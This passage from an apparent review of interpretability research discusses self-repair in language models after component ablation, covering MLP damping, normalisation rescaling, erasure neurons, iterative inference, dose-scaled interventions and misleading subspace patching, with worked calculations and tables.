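where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. They call $D$ the *damping*. It is how much less the MLP layer writes along $v$ because $v$ is present, so it is also how much more it writes along $v$ after an ablation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the average damping was 0.336, which means that the very next MLP layer restores about a third of a removed contribution.

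Most of this comes from how *gated* MLP layers work, which many recent models use. Each neuron in such a layer takes two readings of the stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a function such as SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU returns a small negative number for negative inputs, so when the gate is closed, the neuron still outputs a small amount of the other reading with its sign reversed. If the neuron's output vector points roughly the same way as its input vector, this subtracts a little of what the neuron read. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a given token, and together these small subtractions shrink most directions in the stream.

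Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The cosine between adjacent layers went from $-0.184$ to $+0.021$, compared with $-0.170$ after the same training with an unchanged gate function. The model's loss was 0.165 nats higher than the control's, so the negative part may be useful, or the model may have needed more training to adapt.

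This could plausibly cause compensation without any layer responding specifically to damage. But it can't be the exact mechanism in Chinchilla 7B, which McGrath and colleagues describe as having ordinary two-layer MLPs without gates. Pythia-160M also has no gates, yet its damping was 0.361. That damping comes from active neurons whose output vectors oppose their input vectors, and something similar could explain the erasure in Chinchilla. The averages also don't rule out selective erasure of particular features, such as the copy suppression in GPT-2 Small.

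Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition in the other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, and suggested that dropout might be the reason. Dam and Gopalakrishnan explain each result differently. GPT-2 also damps the previous contribution, but the next layer writes even more in the same direction for other reasons. Phi-3-mini does show opposition once the part of each layer's output common to all tokens is subtracted.

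### Layer removal in other models and tasks

Other studies have found that language models tolerate the loss of a layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones in eight models, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a pattern like Chinchilla's in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers made up for a skipped middle or late layer, but in most of the models they couldn't make up for an early one.

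However, the effect of removing a layer depends heavily on the task. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) zero-ablated single layers in versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The worst losses were 10–30% on factual questions and 60–80% on mathematics. Since all of McGrath and colleagues' prompts tested factual recall, their 70% figure may not apply to reasoning. The difference between tasks doesn't directly measure compensation, though, because mathematical solutions are often long, and small errors can build up over many tokens.

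Late layers that suppress the right answer also appear in newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B counts letters in words, its last attention layer and last two MLP layers each lower the probability of the correct count by about 4 to 9 percentage points. Unembedding alone can't show whether this suppression would shrink if earlier layers contributed less, as it did in Chinchilla.

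McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time, which can hide what several layers do together. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process a sequence through a running state. Mean-ablating one layer lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the model's size. A perturbation of the same size with its entries shuffled did almost the same damage, so the small loss gave little evidence about what the layer had computed. Removing all layers of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-layer losses, far more than the shuffled versions of the same removal did. The shuffled control matched less closely in DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention and MLP layers, where some real ablations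 lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones.

The loss from removing layers together can also be smaller than the sum of the single losses. *Accordion* (2026) tests a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together caused a loss only 15–33% as large as the sum. For layers spaced further apart, the joint loss was within 5% of the sum. Backups would produce the opposite pattern, with a joint loss larger than the sum. The joint loss may be small because the adjacent repeats are useful mainly in combination, so removing any one of them already does much of the damage. *Accordion* cautions that the discrepancy doesn't identify a compensation mechanism.

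## Normalisation and erasure after the loss of one head

Direct effects and ablation effects were only weakly related in Chinchilla 7B, possibly because removing a whole layer is too drastic. Rushing and Nanda expected smaller ablations to give cleaner results. They resample-ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. The results were no cleaner, but they led Rushing and Nanda to two specific mechanisms of self-repair.

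### The measure

Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of the correct next token, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. They defined

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. An output from unrelated text usually has a direct effect near zero, so ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes its direct effect by about $-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

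Measured repair is the total effect minus the direct effect, so it is a net figure. Later components may restore part of the loss, but they may also work worse because they relied on the head. If they restore 0.4 and lose 0.3, the measured repair is 0.1. Rushing and Nanda use the term "breakage" for cases where a helpful head has negative repair, and they don't study those cases.

In Pythia-1B, removing many of the heads changed the logit less than their direct effects implied, and this was true even of some heads in the last layer. The attention heads and the MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. The normalisation must therefore be responsible for the repair in that layer.

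### Repair by normalisation

Let $r$ be the final stream, $w$ the unembedding column for the correct token, and $\sigma$ the size that the normalisation divides by. The logit is $\ell=r\cdot w/\sigma$. Ablating a last-layer head adds some vector $\Delta$ to the stream and changes the size to $\sigma'$, so the new logit is

$$\ell'=\frac{(r+\Delta)\cdot w}{\sigma'}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\big(\ell+\Delta\text{DE}\big),\qquad \Delta\text{DE}=\frac{\Delta\cdot w}{\sigma}.$$

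Subtracting $\ell$ gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\ell+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the ablation shrinks the stream, the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is above one and the first term raises a positive logit. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct-effect change of $-0.5$, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

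The repair here equals $(\sigma/\sigma'-1)(\ell+\Delta\text{DE})$, which depends mostly on the size of the logit and hardly at all on the head's contribution. With the same ratio, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.2 on the same token would raise the logit by about 0.1, so removing a helpful head would appear to improve the prediction.

However, rescaling the final stream multiplies all the logits by the same factor (leaving out constant terms), so it can't change their order or correct an ablation that has put a wrong token on top. It also affects the margin less than it affects a single logit. On the John-and-Mary sentences, where GPT-2 Small's average margin is 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 would restore at most 0.07.

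The stream shrinks when the head's output points partly the same way as the stream itself. If the output $h$ is 5% as long as the stream and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it, zero ablation leaves a squared length of

$$\lVert r-h\rVert^2=\lVert r\rVert^2\,(1-2\times0.05\times0.4+0.05^2)=0.9625\,\lVert r\rVert^2,$$

which gives a ratio of 1.02. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such alignment is common when a head strongly predicts the right token, because other components are probably predicting it too.

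They measured the ratio for head 2 in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, the ratio was above one for 90.66% of tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A practical consequence is that zero-ablating a head can raise the correct logit even where the head's direct effect is positive, as happened with another last-layer head in the same model. But zero ablation isn't always the most extreme choice, since all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts for one head in GPT-2 Small.

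### How much of the repair is normalisation

To estimate the contribution of normalisation across models, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed any self-repair this sum didn't explain to the final normalisation. For each token, they divided that remainder by the ablated head's direct effect, again using only the top 2% of tokens for each head. This ratio averaged around 30% in many layers.

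Rushing and Nanda describe the figure as directional, not precise. Dividing by a small direct effect gives extreme values, so they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Capping alone can create an apparent effect. For example, values of $-50\%$ and $+50\%$ average to zero before capping and 25% after. They also offer another reading of the result, in which normalisation repairs more than the head's entire direct effect in about 30% of cases.

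The paper also describes the 30% in two different ways. The calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect, but the summary and discussion call it a share of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and later parts of the model restore 0.5, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair.

Other experiments suggest that normalisation plays a smaller role on specific tasks. Gong and colleagues repeated their John-and-Mary ablations with every normalisation size fixed at its value in the intact run. The backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero. This made the backups easier to identify, raising the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore doesn't create the backup signal, though it can make unrelated heads appear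 to respond.

Ahmad and colleagues, who argue that one law covers most repair, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to renormalisation. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure. They altered one or two neurons instead of a whole head's output, which probably changes the size of the residual stream less, and they measured a margin between groups of answer words instead of a single logit.

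Models can also use the normalisation. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output vectors but change all the logits by about the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. They affect the output by changing the size of the stream, and therefore how far apart the logits are. Mean-ablating any of the three raised the model's loss, but had no effect in a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A component can thus matter through the normalisation alone, even when unembedding its output shows almost no direct effect.

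### Erasure neurons

The second mechanism is *anti-erasure*, in which erasure weakens when the signal being erased disappears. If a later component cancels 70% of what a head writes, as in the opening section's example, removing the head also removes the cancellation. The self-repair is then 0.7 times the head's direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues had found this erasure in whole MLP layers, alongside the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible. They ablated head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M and selected the tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, the neuron with the largest repair usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer's total effect nearly always favoured the right token, so measuring only the total would have hidden the erasure.

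A few neurons can restore a noticeable part of a head's lost effect. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 8 in layer 30 of Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer repaired 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. These cases again came from the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. If the layer's 11,008 neurons shared a complete repair equally, each would restore about 0.01% of the effect.

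The top neurons explain only part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts, which partly cancel but are considerable in total. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 repairing neurons, a quarter of the layer, accounted for only about half of the total absolute change. The repair from the top few can even exceed the whole loss, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. The label "erasure neuron" fits Llama-7B least well. In the other three models they examined, the top repairing neurons typically opposed the right token in the intact model, but in Llama-7B only the top one did.

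The erasure neurons also vary between prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, no single neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. A researcher therefore can't list the erasure neurons once and freeze them in every later experiment. Some of this erasure may be the generic damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured in the same model, where the next MLP layer restores about a third of a removed contribution. However, damping of most directions would not by itself explain why the leading neurons differ so much between prompts.

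Models also appear to learn erasure during training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers of OLMo 7B at a checkpoint 5% of the way through training. It had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers. This is consistent with erasure having some use on ordinary text, when nothing has been removed from the model.

### Variation between tokens

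Averages over many tokens hide how much self-repair varies from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four handpicked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but on single tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's direct effect. When repair exceeds the direct effect, the model predicts the right token more strongly without the head.

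For the other two heads, the direct effect bore no clear relation to the change in the logit. One was head 14 in layer 20, from the opening section. The other was in the last layer, so no later head or neuron can have caused its scatter. That scatter must come from the normalisation and from the replacement outputs, whose own direct effects vary.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation and follows no simple rule. However, part of the noise could arise even from a simple rule. Under the rescaling formula, repair depends on the size of the correct logit and on the change in scale, and both vary between tokens even when the head's contribution is the same. A plot of repair against direct effect alone would therefore show scatter.

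### Can ablation still find the important heads?

Rushing and Nanda partly defend ablation. Researchers looking for a circuit don't need exact effect sizes, because they only need to decide which components belong in it. Importance is also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components matter far more than the rest. If one head has an effect of 3 and most others have effects below 0.1, losing 70% of the signal still leaves that head at 0.9, clearly above most others.

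This works best when repair is partial, as it was for most heads on ordinary text. It fails when repair is complete or overcorrects, which Rushing and Nanda acknowledge may happen on narrow sets of prompts. On the John-and-Mary sentences, for example, removing all three name movers hardly lowered the margin.

Ablation can misrank borderline components if repair varies between them. Suppose that, without repair, removing one head would have an effect of 0.5 and removing another an effect of 0.2. If later components restore 70% of the first loss and none of the second, ablation gives 0.15 and 0.2, and the order reverses. A researcher with a cut-off between those values would wrongly keep the second head and discard the first.

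Even where the defence works, it applies only to the ranking of components. A statement such as "this head accounts for 10% of the behaviour" would still be unreliable, and so would a comparison between models with different amounts of repair.

### Iterative inference

Normalisation and erasure explain how a network can repair itself without having learned to cope with damage. The iterative-inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the current prediction, is a broader explanation of why self-repair might be common.

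A toy calculation shows why this predicts repair. Suppose the target logit is 8 and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap. They add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 7.5. Without the first layer, the other three add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. The missing layer had a direct effect of 4, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.5, so the self-repair is 3.5. This happens without any dedicated backup layer, because each remaining layer applies the same rule to a larger gap.

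The same calculation predicts that removing the last layer has its full effect of 0.5, because no layer remains to close the gap, while removing the first layer is followed by the most repair. Chinchilla fits this prediction near the end of the network, where repair ran out, but not in the early layers, where removal did a lot of damage. Iterative inference may therefore describe only the layers that come after the network has gathered the information it needs.

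Rushing and Nanda tested the hypothesis that a head has less effect when its input indicates that its task is already done. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads and ran the model again. The direct effect of head 1 in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium fell in proportion to how much of its output they added. Such "self-repressing" heads fit the hypothesis, but other heads became stronger, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

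The other positive evidence comes from the name movers. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model too, so they are not purely reserves. The experiment that gave the backup heads the name movers' input is weaker evidence. As Rushing and Nanda note, that swap is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between. Such a large ablation provides little independent evidence about what happens in an ordinary run.

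The apparent lack of repair for induction and previous-token heads is evidence against the hypothesis, and so are circuits with several dependent steps. In the John-and-Mary circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads supply information that the name movers need, rather than improve a guess. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several heads to share.

Later work supports refinement more than repair. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. From about the middle of the network, the layers mainly strengthened what was already in the residual stream and brought the prediction closer to its final form. These layers were as important for the output as the early ones, but skipping one of them changed what later layers wrote much less.

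In the toy calculation, by contrast, removing the first layer doubles what every later layer adds. Csordás and colleagues interpret the late layers as making mostly independent adjustments, which wouldn't compensate for one another. But their measure covers the whole vector a layer writes, so it could miss a response that is small overall but points towards the answer.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) call their account "guess-then-refine". They used existing probes (small decoders, one for each layer) to turn the stream into a prediction at every depth. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across four models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early guesses. However, the probes are trained to match the final output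 as closely as possible, so when they have little information they should favour common words whether or not the model is guessing.

An intervention by Gupta and colleagues is more relevant to repair. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question and replaced its activation at the answer position with one from a sentiment task. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they did it in a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers can evidently recover the task from the rest of the prompt if enough of them remain. This resembles what iterative inference predicts, but an early replacement may also have little effect because the activation at that position doesn't yet contain much information about the task.

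### Recovery in tabular models

In *Is One Layer Enough?*, researchers skipped one layer at a time in six tabular models and used separately trained decoders to measure accuracy after every remaining layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, accuracy often dropped just after the gap and then recovered. The paper presents this recovery as further support for iterative inference.

This pattern can occur without any layer responding to the loss. Suppose two layers each add 1 towards the right label, whatever the other does, and any positive total gives the right answer. If the first layer is skipped, the total at that point is 0, so the decoder can only guess. After the second layer, the total is 1 and the answer is right again. Accuracy has recovered, but the second layer's contribution hasn't changed, so self-repair is zero by Rushing and Nanda's formula.

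The accuracy measure, ROC-AUC, makes this more likely because it depends only on how a model ranks the examples and can stay the same while every margin shrinks. Detecting repair would require measuring each layer's direct effect on the margin as well as its total effect. Without the direct effect, the experiment can't distinguish repair from plain redundancy, so it adds little to the evidence from language models.

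The paper's other experiment tests repeated refinement more directly, using a small model trained to apply a single layer up to six times. This model performed almost as well as one with six different layers while using about 20% of the parameters, so a network can do this task by repeating one operation. But the looped model was trained to work that way, so its success doesn't show that the ordinary six-layer model does the same.

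## Repair or standing opposition: true-or-false verdicts in four models

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later parts of the network were already opposing the component before it was removed, and that this opposition shrinks once the component is gone. They disagree with the iterative-inference account, which holds that later layers do more because earlier work is missing.

An ordinary ablation can't settle the question because it compares only two states. In the toy networks of the opening section, a later component writes either $-1.4a$ (erasure) or $\max(0,\,1.4-2.8a)$ (backup). Taking $a$ from 1 to 0 raises its output by 1.4 in both cases. Lowering $a$ in steps tells them apart:

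| Value of $a$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure writes | −1.4 | −1.05 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Backup writes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

As $a$ is gradually removed, erasure changes linearly from the start, while this backup does nothing until half of $a$ is gone. Ahmad and colleagues therefore replaced deletion with a graded intervention to distinguish the two.

### The task and its core neurons

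Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classified short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The analysis used only the pairs in which a model classified both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The margin is the average logit of "True" and its spelling variants minus that of "False" and its variants, with the sign reversed for false statements.

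The paper calls the MLP neurons that stood out in each model the *core*. The core is one neuron in layer 18 in Llama and two neurons in each of the other models. Swapping the core's activations between the two statements of a pair lowered the sum of their margins by 53–57%.

The core carries about a quarter of the verdict, measured against the effect of exchanging every activation in the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that it carries about half of the total effect, but an exchange replaces the core's signal with the opposite signal rather than just removing it. Exchanging every activation would therefore turn the margin into its negative, a drop of 200%.

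### The dose scale

Suppose a core neuron reads 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint, 2, is what the two statements share, and the distance from it carries the information about truth. If $a$ is the neuron's normal value on a statement and $m$ is the pair's midpoint, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a *dose* of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

As before, $+1$ is the neuron's normal value and $-1$ is its partner's. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. Every ablation is a dose too:

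| Intervention | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean ablation (neuron set to 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange with the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation (neuron set to 0) | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation pushes the model towards "false" on both statements here, so it is not a neutral choice. On the true statement, it reverses the neuron's normal signal and makes it larger, while on the false one it doubles the normal signal for the right answer. If the margin responds linearly, testing only true statements would make the neuron look three times as important as it does under mean ablation, and testing only false ones would suggest that the neuron hurts performance. The two methods would agree on the average over both.

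Mean ablation has a similar problem with individual pairs. If the neuron's values for another pair are 2.7 and 2.3, setting it to the dataset average of 2 gives the true statement a dose of $-2.5$. The smaller the pair's contrast, the larger the dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. With resample ablation, the dose depends on chance. When the replacement comes from a random statement in the same task, the dose is near $+1$ if that statement belongs to the same class and near $-1$ if it doesn't.

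A researcher who tries to remove a component may therefore be strengthening the opposite answer, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Part of what looks like erratic repair could then be a consistent response to interventions that vary in strength.

### Counterweights and relays

To see how later parts respond, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and then tested one later *direction* at a time. Most of these directions are single MLP neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads or whole MLP layers. For each direction, the researchers replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive result means the direction supports the right answer, and a negative result means it opposes it.

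Between doses of $+1$ and $-1$, the result approximately follows

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\,\lambda .$$

The test detects only what differs between the two statements. Some of that difference reaches the direction from the core, so it shrinks as the dose falls, vanishes at 0 and changes sign below 0. This is the term with the slope $\gamma$. The rest arrives by other routes and doesn't depend on the dose, which gives the constant term, *own*. (In the fits, true and false statements share a slope but have separate constants.)

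A direction with a positive slope is a *relay*, because it passes on the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false" is a clear counterweight, with a constant of $-0.39$ and a slope of $-0.40$:

| Dose | Straight line | Measured (average of both classes) |
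|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.59 |

In the intact model this neuron lowers the margin by 0.76. At a dose of $-1$ it has almost no effect, and beyond that it supports the right answer. The neuron opposes the core throughout, but the core's signal changes sides. Comparing only $+1$ with $-1$ would show a gain of 0.8, which could be mistaken for repair. Ahmad and colleagues limit the law to doses between $+1$ and $-1$ because, as the last rows show, the response eventually levels off beyond full inversion while the line keeps rising.

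### How well the line holds

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

These counts cover only part of each model. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the weights, keeping those that most strongly raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity. A component whose output doesn't correspond to readable words could respond to the core just as strongly and be left out of the sample. The task is also narrow, with one type of question and one answer token.

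Lines fitted to the responses at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$ explained 65–91% of the variance in responses measured at $+½$ and $-½$, depending on the model. The median error was about 9% of a direction's range. A component that stayed flat and then switched on abruptly would fit much worse.

A quadratic through the same three doses fits even better, with about one-sixth of the line's squared error, so the response bends slightly. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves. The new doses also lie between the fitted ones, which makes them easier to predict than doses outside the range.

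Averaging could also hide switches, because each measured point is an average over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, the average could still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require checking the shape of the response on individual statements.

### Where the slope comes from

If the opposition is always present, the weights should contain a trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that each later direction uses to read the residual stream. Directions with a closer match, relative to randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

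The match predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, so the weights don't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. The match also predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. These two predictions are hard to separate because the effect at a dose of $+1$ is the constant plus the slope.

The counterweights also appear in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning didn't create them. Final normalisation can't explain them either, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number, which can't change the contribution's sign. The 4.5% limit on normalisation's share comes from one featured neuron in each of three models. This limit applies only to exchanged activations, because deleting a component is more likely to shrink the residual stream.

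### The backup heads on the dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 Small. They used two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and made each pair by swapping the two names. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough for the core to affect them. Seven of these followed a straight line, all of them counterweights: the copy-suppression head 10.7, the third name mover and five of the backups.

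Two more backups didn't respond measurably. The last of the ten, the negative head 11.10, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers gave head 10.7 the same dose as the name movers. This suggests that the core affects 11.10 mainly through 10.7.

They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This fits head 10.7 well, which already suppresses copying in the intact model. Its slope is $-0.89$, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

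A backup head with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight documented backup heads, as a group, already helped in the intact model.

Even a completely dormant backup can produce a straight line. The network that Gong and colleagues used in their proof has the output $y=q+(1-q)\,b$, with the backup $b$ equal to 1. Ablating $b$ lowers the output by $1-q$. If a researcher lowers $q$ from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25, the backup takes over and this effect rises in a straight line, from 0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Judged by its slope, the backup would be classed as a counterweight, although it never opposed anything.

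Whether the response is straight and whether the component was opposing are therefore separate questions. The dose experiments are good evidence against abrupt switches, at least on average, but standing opposition also requires a negative contribution at a dose of $+1$. By the fitted lines, about 40 of the 52 counterweights in the four larger models meet this condition, and the others are neutral or already helpful. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 at full inversion, as a gradual backup would.

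Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model could become active only after an ablation. They call this genuine gating and say their work does not rule it out.

### A slope that depends on the rest of the model

They also describe the slope as a fixed coefficient, but it may hold only for a given state of the other components. In $y=q+(1-q)\,b$, the output is linear in $q$ for any fixed $b$, but the slope is 0 when $b=1$ and 1 when $b=0$.

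Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this kind of dependence by subtracting a component's denoising effect from its noising effect. They call the difference the *interaction*. It is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, because the component's effect is then the same whether the other components have their clean or corrupted values.

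In GPT-2 Small, the interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and grew roughly in proportion to the change in the head's activation. It was also negative for the backup heads, which helps explain why ordinary noising gives them such low scores. Purely linear opposition would produce no interaction, so the compensation in this circuit must include something beyond linear opposition, even if each head's response looks linear when a researcher varies one signal and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed.

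### Release and backup measured separately

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into parts. They zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name in John-and-Mary sentences and added up how the direct contributions of the remaining components changed:

$$\text{repair}=\text{release}+\text{backup}+\text{normalisation}.$$

*Release* is the weakening of the copy-suppression heads, and *backup* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Backup supplied 0.51 logits of this, and release supplied 0.32 by removing most of the 0.41 logits of suppression in the intact model.

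The balance varied greatly between models of the Pythia family, even though the researchers removed a similar direct contribution from each:

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Release of copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Change in other heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Change in MLP layers | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
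| Normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss left in the margin | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.58 |

In Pythia-410M, most of the repair comes from the release of copy suppression. In Pythia-1B, that release explains none of the repair. Other heads supply all of it and overcorrect, leaving the margin higher than before the ablation. In Pythia-12B, neither response is large, and about two-thirds of the lost margin is not recovered.

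But the split probably understates standing opposition, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads in each Pythia model as copy-suppression heads. If any other component was opposing the answer and then opposed it less, its change counts as backup.

Another of their experiments separates the two groups more directly. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from what selected later heads read, rather than ablating the retrieval heads entirely. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they respond directly to the signal they suppress. The backup heads barely changed, or contributed slightly less. Their response to a full ablation must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the network. Comparing the removed head's output weights with the backup's input weights would miss this dependence.

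## Interventions that create states the model never reaches

Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is, but an intervention can make a component look important when the model doesn't normally use it for the task. The best-studied example is *subspace patching*, which transfers only part of an activation vector from one input to another.

Researchers patch subspaces because a whole layer carries many kinds of information, while the feature they want to locate may occupy a single direction. Let $h$ be a layer's activation on the input under test, $h'$ its activation on the input that supplies the new value, and $v$ a direction of length one. The patched activation is

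$$h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v .$$

It has the new value along $v$ and keeps the old value in every direction perpendicular to $v$.

### A patch through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how such interventions can mislead. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x,0,x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. They call $h_1$ *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call $h_2$ *dormant* because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The input therefore affects the output only through $h_3$.

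Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 gives:

| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their mixed direction works as well as patching $h_3$. The two inputs differ along the mixed direction because they differ in $h_1$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ to the hidden state. The 2 in $h_2$ then adds 4 to the output. Although $h_2$ is zero for every input, a researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the mixed direction carries $x$.

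MLP layers have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, each has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the layer's output.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

On the John-and-Mary sentences, the S-inhibition heads produce a signal that steers the name movers' attention away from one of the two name positions. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads but had shown no significant role in the circuit. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces a chosen output when patched. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

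| Patched activation | Reduction in margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

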